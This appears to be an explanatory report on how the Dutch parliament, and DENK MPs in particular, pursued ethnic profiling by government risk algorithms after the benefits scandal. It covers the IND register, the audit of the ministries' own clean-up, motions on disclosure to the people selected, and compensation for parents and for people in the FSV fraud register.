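The IND had used a risk model for companies. In 2011 it decided to also record whether a company's directors were Dutch, Western, non-Western or a mixture, in case this later proved useful as an indicator. Its own lawyers warned in 2017 that this amounted to ethnic profiling, but the IND did not stop until 2021. Eric van der Burg, the state secretary responsible, said the IND should never have recorded the information, but that the model had not used it.

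Van Baarle called the register racist, and Brekelmans asked why he did not say "discriminatory", since racism was about skin colour. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Bericht dat de IND zich schuldig zou maken aan etnisch profileren*, the official record of the debate, Van Baarle replied that the IND had assumed that people from certain countries were more likely to break the rules. He saw this as superiority thinking, because it implied that people from elsewhere were less able to learn and follow Dutch rules. He argued that this assumption was racist even if the people were Russians.

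Brekelmans agreed that the register was wrong and even that it was ethnic profiling. But he said that it distinguished Western from non-Western, a division that does not follow skin colour, and that there were no victims if nobody had used the information. He also warned against banning nationality from the IND's work altogether. The service cannot assess an asylum claim without it, and he thought profiles acceptable when there was a specific reason for them, for example if Russian intelligence officers were travelling on tourist visas. Dekker-Abdulaziz replied that this was a concrete reason to act, which is different from having an algorithm predict fraud. Brekelmans answered that it depended on what was proportionate. He would not find it strange to look more closely at a student visa application from Russia, China or Iran if those countries were trying to obtain sensitive knowledge.

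Van Baarle had the better case on the definition. The UN convention against racial discrimination covers descent and national or ethnic origin as well as colour, and Dutch criminal law interprets "race" the same way. He did not need to prove that officials believed one group was superior, which is hard to prove because an official could believe that a group makes more mistakes without considering it inferior. Brekelmans was more convincing about the consequences, because nobody had shown that the register had affected any company.

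Van Baarle wanted an outside investigation to settle that. He said that staff could see the information in the IND's computer system and that their decisions did not depend on the model alone. Van der Burg admitted that he could not rule out that the information had influenced someone, but he refused an investigation because he said none could reveal what employees had been thinking. Van Baarle then tabled two motions, one condemning the IND for ethnic profiling and one asking for the investigation. Van der Burg advised against the second motion and denied that any ethnic profiling had taken place. When Brekelmans asked, he also confirmed that this motion contained two errors: the IND had recorded broad categories instead of countries of birth, and had not kept a separate blacklist.

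### What the House and the government acknowledged

Azarkan, not Van Baarle, tabled DENK's successful motion on institutional racism at the benefits office, together with Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals, on 7 July 2022. *Motie van de leden Azarkan en Van Raan* (2022) cites an opinion that the Institute for Human Rights wrote at the House's request. In Azarkan and Van Raan's summary, the Institute defines institutional racism as processes, policy or rules of institutions that lead to structural discrimination on grounds of race. Unlike Van Baarle's argument about the IND, this definition does not depend on what officials believe.

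The motion stated that institutional racism had no place in the benefits office or anywhere else in government and had to be fought forcefully. *Toeslagen*, the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, shows that state secretary Aukje de Vries gave no advice on the motion because it only expressed an opinion of the House.

The House adopted the motion that evening. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Toeslagen* lists the governing parties (VVD, D66, CDA and ChristenUnie) among those in favour. The PVV, Forum for Democracy, JA21 and the Van Haga group voted against. The wording helps to explain the broad support, because a party could vote for the motion without accepting that institutional racism had occurred.

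By then the government had gone further than the motion. Azarkan and Van Raan recalled that Marnix van Rij, the state secretary for taxation, had earlier declined to say whether there had been institutional racism. But in a letter of 30 May 2022, the government concluded that there had been institutional racism in the benefits office's checks. Van Rij repeated this in September in reply to Sylvana Simons of the anti-racist party BIJ1. In Simons and Van Rij's *Vragen van het lid Simons (BIJ1) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financën* (2022), he explained that the office's methods had made some groups, including people of other nationalities, more likely to face a manual check without a sound basis, and he called the resulting inequality unintended. On 30 May the government also acknowledged institutional racism in the tax authority's use of FSV, a separate system.

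Simons had asked why Surinamese and Caribbean parents were the most likely to be victims of the scandal, followed by Moroccan and Turkish parents. Van Rij had no explanation. He said the office had no data on ethnicity and had not actively selected people by it, though some CAF investigations had involved childminding agencies whose owners or customers came from these groups. The Dutch-nationality indicator cannot explain why Caribbean parents were among the most likely victims, because the office registered Caribbean Dutch people living in the Netherlands as Dutch, so the model gave them no extra points for nationality.

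## What Van Baarle and DENK demanded: scrutiny of algorithms, accountability and compensation

DENK asked the government to let outsiders inspect its other algorithms, to tell people that the risk model had selected them, and to provide wider compensation. The government's acknowledgement of institutional racism did not require it to do either of the first two.

### Ministries checking themselves

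After the cabinet fell in 2021, the House adopted two motions by Lilian Marijnissen of the Socialist Party and Jesse Klaver of GroenLinks. In them, the House asked the government to find out where it used nationality, ethnicity and place of birth in risk models, and to correct any unlawful or improper use. Officials called the operation "Motie#21", after the number of Marijnissen's motion. Each ministry listed its uses of such data, checked whether they were lawful and then had to correct or delete any that were not.

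In a committee debate with Van Huffelen on 22 March 2022, Van Baarle objected that the ministries were judging themselves. Van Huffelen had moved from benefits to digital affairs that January. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), he compared the operation to "Wij van Wc-eend", a Dutch catchphrase from an advertisement in which the makers of a toilet cleaner recommend their own product. He cited a recent example from an earlier debate, where it had emerged that the Interior Ministry, where Van Huffelen worked, had discriminated in its checks on the population register. He asked how the ministry could have missed this when it was reviewing its own systems at the time.

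He also asked whether all ministries used the same definition of "origin-related" data. Van Huffelen believed they did, but said she would have to check.

Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV objected that a computer has no prejudices, and that if the government stopped recording certain characteristics, it could no longer check whether it was discriminating. Van Baarle replied that self-learning algorithms can exclude people, and that the purpose of the data matters. He would ban using origin to pick welfare recipients for checks, but allow it for research or to achieve equal representation. The benefits office's model shows that Van Weerdenburg was wrong about computers, but she was right that testing for discrimination requires data on the characteristic in question. Van Baarle's distinction would allow such testing.

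### Three motions in March 2022

A week later, on 29 March, Van Baarle tabled two motions on discriminatory algorithms with Barbara Kathmann of Labour and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party. He also co-signed a more far-reaching motion by Leijten, as did Kathmann, Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks and Wybren van Haga, who led his own group. The Tweede Kamer's *Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit* contains the texts and the state secretary's advice, and its *Stemmingen moties Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit* (2022) records the House's vote on 5 April.

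| Motion | Request to the government | Advice | Governing parties in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 827, Van Baarle | Have outsiders check the results of the clean-up of discriminatory algorithms | Advised against | D66, ChristenUnie | Rejected |
| 829, Van Baarle | Actively spread the guide to "non-discrimination by design" among private parties that may process data related to origin | Left to the House | All four | Adopted |
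| 833, Leijten | Stop risk profiling without a specific suspicion until the government has cleaned up its data and carried out a human rights test | Advised against | None | Rejected |

Van Huffelen did not rule out an external check, but she asked Van Baarle to hold motion 827 until officials had briefed the House on the clean-up, and said she would otherwise advise against it. She said some ministries already used outside help and it was too early to make an external check standard for all of them. Van Baarle answered that ministries got this help only if they asked for it, so it was not guaranteed in every case that needed it. He asked what harm it could do to have experts check at the end for anything the ministries had missed. Leijten added that a progress briefing was irrelevant to whether someone independent should check the work.

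Van Baarle had the better argument, because a ministry that does not recognise a problem is unlikely to ask for help with it, and waiting for the briefing would not have changed that. He put the motion to a vote anyway, and it failed, with parties holding 76 of the 150 seats voting against it.

Motion 833 was a harder case. In the committee debate, Van Huffelen had said that the tax authority could not check every tax return, so it had to select some. Leijten replied that it could do this on neutral grounds, for example by checking everyone who deducted gifts to charity in a given year. Van Huffelen then said that the government was not allowed to select people on personal characteristics and should stop immediately wherever it still did so. Their positions were closer than they sounded, and much depended on what counted as profiling.

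In the debate on the motions, Leijten asked for a guarantee that no ministry was still using risk models unlawfully. Van Huffelen could not give one before the ministries had finished their research, but thought a government-wide halt was too drastic. Van Baarle argued that the scandal had come from putting efficiency and fraud control above the protection of citizens. He said the government should stop using its models because it did not know whether there were more "racist monsters" among them.

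Kathmann suggested a compromise that would forbid profiling unless there were good grounds for it. Van Huffelen found that too vague. The motion's wording strengthened her case, because "risk profiling without a specific suspicion" could cover a great deal of routine supervision. But she had no answer to what would happen in the meantime to people selected by a faulty model. The House did adopt, with DENK's support, a motion by Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz that required a human rights assessment before the government used algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. That motion dealt with future algorithms, while Leijten's would have suspended existing ones.

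### The external check

Van Huffelen began to carry out motion 827 seven weeks after the House rejected it. In the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), dated 23 May, she wrote that she was exploring an external check with the Auditdienst Rijk, the government's internal audit service. The service is independent of the ministries' policy departments but is part of the government, so it was less external than the outside experts Van Baarle had mentioned.

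In a committee debate on 15 June 2023, Van Baarle called the clean-up complete chaos and the planned check a "farce" (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). The auditors were assigned to examine how the ministries had set up the work, not whether the results were accurate, correct or complete. He asked how anyone could call that a test.

Van Baarle also complained that ministries had used different definitions. All had looked at nationality, ethnicity and place of birth, as the original motions required, but by his count only four had also looked at country of birth, three at race and one at descent. Van Huffelen replied that he had misunderstood the process. Ministries had first checked whether they recorded a characteristic, and had left it out only if they did not. The method is sensible, but it depends on each ministry knowing what it records, which is one of the things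 an external check should have tested.

Van Baarle asked why the police had been left out, but Van Huffelen pointed out that they were in the Justice Ministry's report of July 2022. The intelligence service AIVD was indeed left out, because a separate committee supervises it.

Van Huffelen said that most of the data processing appeared to have a sufficient legal basis. Three ministries had found something that needed action or further study:

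- The Interior Ministry had to change a register of passport alerts because its use of origin was disproportionate. It was also still examining how it hired external staff.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs was answering questions from the privacy regulator about a risk model for short-stay visas.
- The Ministry of Defence had found that the military police used nationality or place of birth in risk profiles, but had judged this lawful.

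The auditors' findings reached the House on 2 December 2024, two years and eight months after Van Baarle tabled his motion. State secretary Zsolt Szabó summarised them in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024). He wrote that the ministries had taken steps to make the work accurate and complete and had visibly tested whether their use of the data was lawful, but had tested for improper use in different ways. Szabó accepted four of the five recommendations. He rejected the fifth, that one central office should report on progress for all ministries, because each minister is responsible for their own ministry's data.

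This supports part of Van Baarle's criticism. The auditors examined the ministries' procedures, so their report cannot prove that the ministries found every discriminatory algorithm. Their first recommendation was to agree on a common starting point next time, close to what he had been requesting since March 2022. "Farce" was too strong, though, because the auditors did look at how ministries had safeguarded accuracy and completeness. The motion also had more effect than most failed motions. Without it, there might have been no review beyond the ministries' own reports.

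### From a guide to a legal duty

The guide in motion 829 sets out steps developers can take to keep an algorithm from discriminating. Van Baarle was happy to see it spread, but he doubted that companies and public bodies would follow a voluntary guide. In the March 2022 committee debate he pointed out that the GDPR requires "privacy by design", meaning organisations must build in privacy from the start, and asked why the law should not require the same for non-discrimination. Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD was interested but unsure what such a law would add, since discrimination was already illegal.

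A good answer to her doubt is that a ban on discrimination applies once someone has been disadvantaged, and people can rarely tell that an algorithm has singled them out. A duty to take precautions would apply earlier, and a regulator could check compliance without waiting for a victim. For example, the benefits office never recorded why it had chosen its indicators, and a duty to document such choices would have exposed that early on.

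On 30 June 2022, Van Baarle, Leijten and colleagues (2022) asked in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s* for a bill as soon as possible that would require the government and companies to use concrete safeguards against discrimination when developing and using algorithms. The result of the vote was not found. A year later, Van Baarle was still complaining that Van Huffelen would not make laws and kept waiting for the EU. Van Huffelen had said in 2022 that she wanted to combine the existing tests, make them more binding and link them to the EU's planned rules on AI.

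Ergin took up the subject in early 2025. The Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* contains two of his motions. In one, he asked for a list of all algorithms whose selections could affect people without meaningful human involvement. The other concerned the guide. The House rejected both on 4 March (Tweede Kamer, 2025), although D66, NSC and the ChristenUnie supported them.

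### Telling people that the model had selected them

Azarkan asked his questions in May 2022, after news that the tax authority had used the model's scores more widely than the House had been told, including in fraud investigations. He asked what had happened, why the benefits office had discriminated and when everything would finally come out. State Secretary De Vries could promise little. She replied that she had shared all the information then known and that an external study would look for more. She also defended risk selection in general, arguing that the government needs to decide where to check or help people and that a distinction is not necessarily discriminatory if there is a justification for it.

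On 7 July 2022 Azarkan and Van Raan asked the government in a motion to write to the 79,000 people whom staff had checked after the model selected them. The letter was to explain the selection and possible next steps, as the tax authority had done for people in FSV. De Vries advised against the motion. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, she said the external study had to come first because the government did not yet know what to tell people.

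The House rejected the motion that evening. According to the votes published by the Tweede Kamer, the PVV supported the letter, which would have told individuals that a model that scored nationality had selected them, but voted against the motion condemning institutional racism in general. All four governing parties opposed the letter and supported the motion on institutional racism.

De Vries had reason to wait on the consequences, which were still under investigation. But the government already knew whom staff had checked, and those people had never learned why, because the staff did not know either. A short letter could have told them that much. Her argument for waiting also became much weaker after PwC reported in 2023 and the ministry published its own studies in January 2024.

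### Consequences for officials and compulsory measures

In the June 2023 committee debate, Van Baarle also asked how many citizens ministries had informed about improper use of their data, and what consequences those who had built discriminatory algorithms had faced. Van Huffelen said that the clean-up had so far found no cases with consequences for individuals. Her answer covered only what the ministries had found in their own searches and did not deny the harm in the benefits scandal.

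A month earlier, in a debate on the follow-up to the parliamentary inquiry into childcare benefit, Van Baarle (2023) stated in *Motie van het lid Van Baarle* that institutional racism was at the root of the "toeslagenmisdaad" (benefits crime), his usual word for the scandal. He noted that measures against discrimination differed between ministries and were often non-binding. He asked the government to apply them across all ministries, make them compulsory where possible and report on them in its annual report on operations.

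He returned to this in September 2024, after news that one in ten central government employees experienced racism at work. One motion called for compulsory measures in every ministry. Another, listed in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Het bericht dat een op de tien rijksambtenaren racisme*, called for the dismissal of any government employee who had demonstrably discriminated or carried out discriminatory policy. The missing records would make the second motion difficult to apply to the benefits office's choice of the nationality indicator. Junior staff could also be dismissed for following instructions.

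He then softened the first motion. *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Van Baarle* (Van Baarle, 2024) cited experts who considered compulsory measures useful and sometimes necessary, but asked only for agreements under which every government organisation would pursue the same goals. No voting results turned up for these motions or for the one from May 2023.

By June 2026 the debate was about a "discrimination test" that public bodies use to check their own policies and services for discrimination. The government had decided to keep it voluntary and set up a team to encourage its use. Van Baarle wanted to make the test for public services compulsory throughout the public sector and have organisations periodically complete a second test, for policy processes. The House rejected this on 16 June, with only the SP, PRO, Volt, the Party for the Animals and DENK voting for it, according to the Tweede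 Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2026).

The same day, the House adopted a milder motion by Mpanzu Bamenga of D66, with the support of the VVD and CDA. It asked the government to aim for as many organisations as possible to use the test, except those with a comparable instrument of their own, but did not make the test mandatory. The Tweede Kamer's debate record lists Van Baarle as a co-signatory of the motion.

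### Compensation for parents

Under the recovery scheme, registered parents first get a quick assessment. If it shows that the benefits office wronged them, they receive €30,000, even if they lost less. They can then have a case handler review their file year by year, and they receive more if the calculated compensation is above that amount. After that, they can claim further damages, for example for a lost home or job. Their children receive a separate payment of €2,000 to €10,000, depending on age.

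The later stages matter because €30,000 is not much for the worst cases. If the invented family that owed €28,800 after three years had repaid everything, it would have only €1,200 left from the payment, which would hardly make up for years of debt. Yet the fixed payments alone come to about €1.3 billion for the 43,753 parents recognised by the end of 2025. If the insiders who spoke to *NRC* are right that at least 20,000 of those parents were not victims, some €600 million went to people who should not have received it.

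DENK's interventions on the scheme dealt mainly with its pace and the position of parents in it. In the 2022–2023 parliamentary year, Azarkan proposed letting parents hire their own damage experts and having the House's finance committee examine the organisation that runs the scheme. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Planning Belastingdienst inzake de afhandeling van de toeslagenaffaire* lists both motions. Such an expert could help parents show what they lost when claiming further damages. In May 2023 Van Baarle tabled a motion to maintain the one-year deadline for decisions, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Opvolging van het rapport Ongekend onrecht*. The results of these votes were not found.

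Being selected by the risk model does not in itself entitle anyone to money under the scheme. Azarkan asked in May 2022 whether the use of the model would lead to a new compensation scheme. De Vries did not announce a new scheme and referred to the existing schemes for childcare benefit and to another being prepared for FSV.

This has some logic, because selection led to a check but not always to a loss. In more than a third of the childcare checks, staff left the benefit unchanged or raised it. A parent whose benefit they wrongly stopped may qualify because of how the office treated them, not because of their score. The gap is larger for housing benefit, which accounted for about 66,000 of the 92,000 checks. The recovery scheme is for victims of the problems with childcare benefit, so a tenant whom the model selected partly for not being Dutch has no claim under it.

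### Compensation for people in the fraud register

Van Baarle's main proposal on compensation was a broader scheme for people in the FSV register than the one the government was proposing. In *Motie van het lid Van Baarle*, tabled on 22 June 2023, Van Baarle (2023) noted that the register had contained 270,000 people and that thousands of officials had had access to their private data for years. He wanted payments for at least everyone whose race, ethnic background, nationality, religion or political preference the tax authority had recorded in the register.

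The motion did not ask for a payment to all 270,000, but the people it named would not have had to show that their entry had harmed them. The argument for this is that people can hardly trace what officials did with a register that so many officials could open. The objection is that someone whose nationality appeared in a file that nobody used would be paid, while someone refused a payment plan because of an ordinary fraud signal might get nothing unless the broader scheme also covered them.

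No result turned up for the vote on this motion either. In the same debate, Van Baarle also co-signed a motion by the independent MP Pieter Omtzigt, which the Tweede Kamer (2023) lists in its amended form. The motion called for a plan to have municipalities correct unjustified labels of fraud or of "deliberate intent or gross negligence". A label the tax authority had passed on could still count against someone elsewhere after the authority had closed its own register, so money would not have solved that problem.
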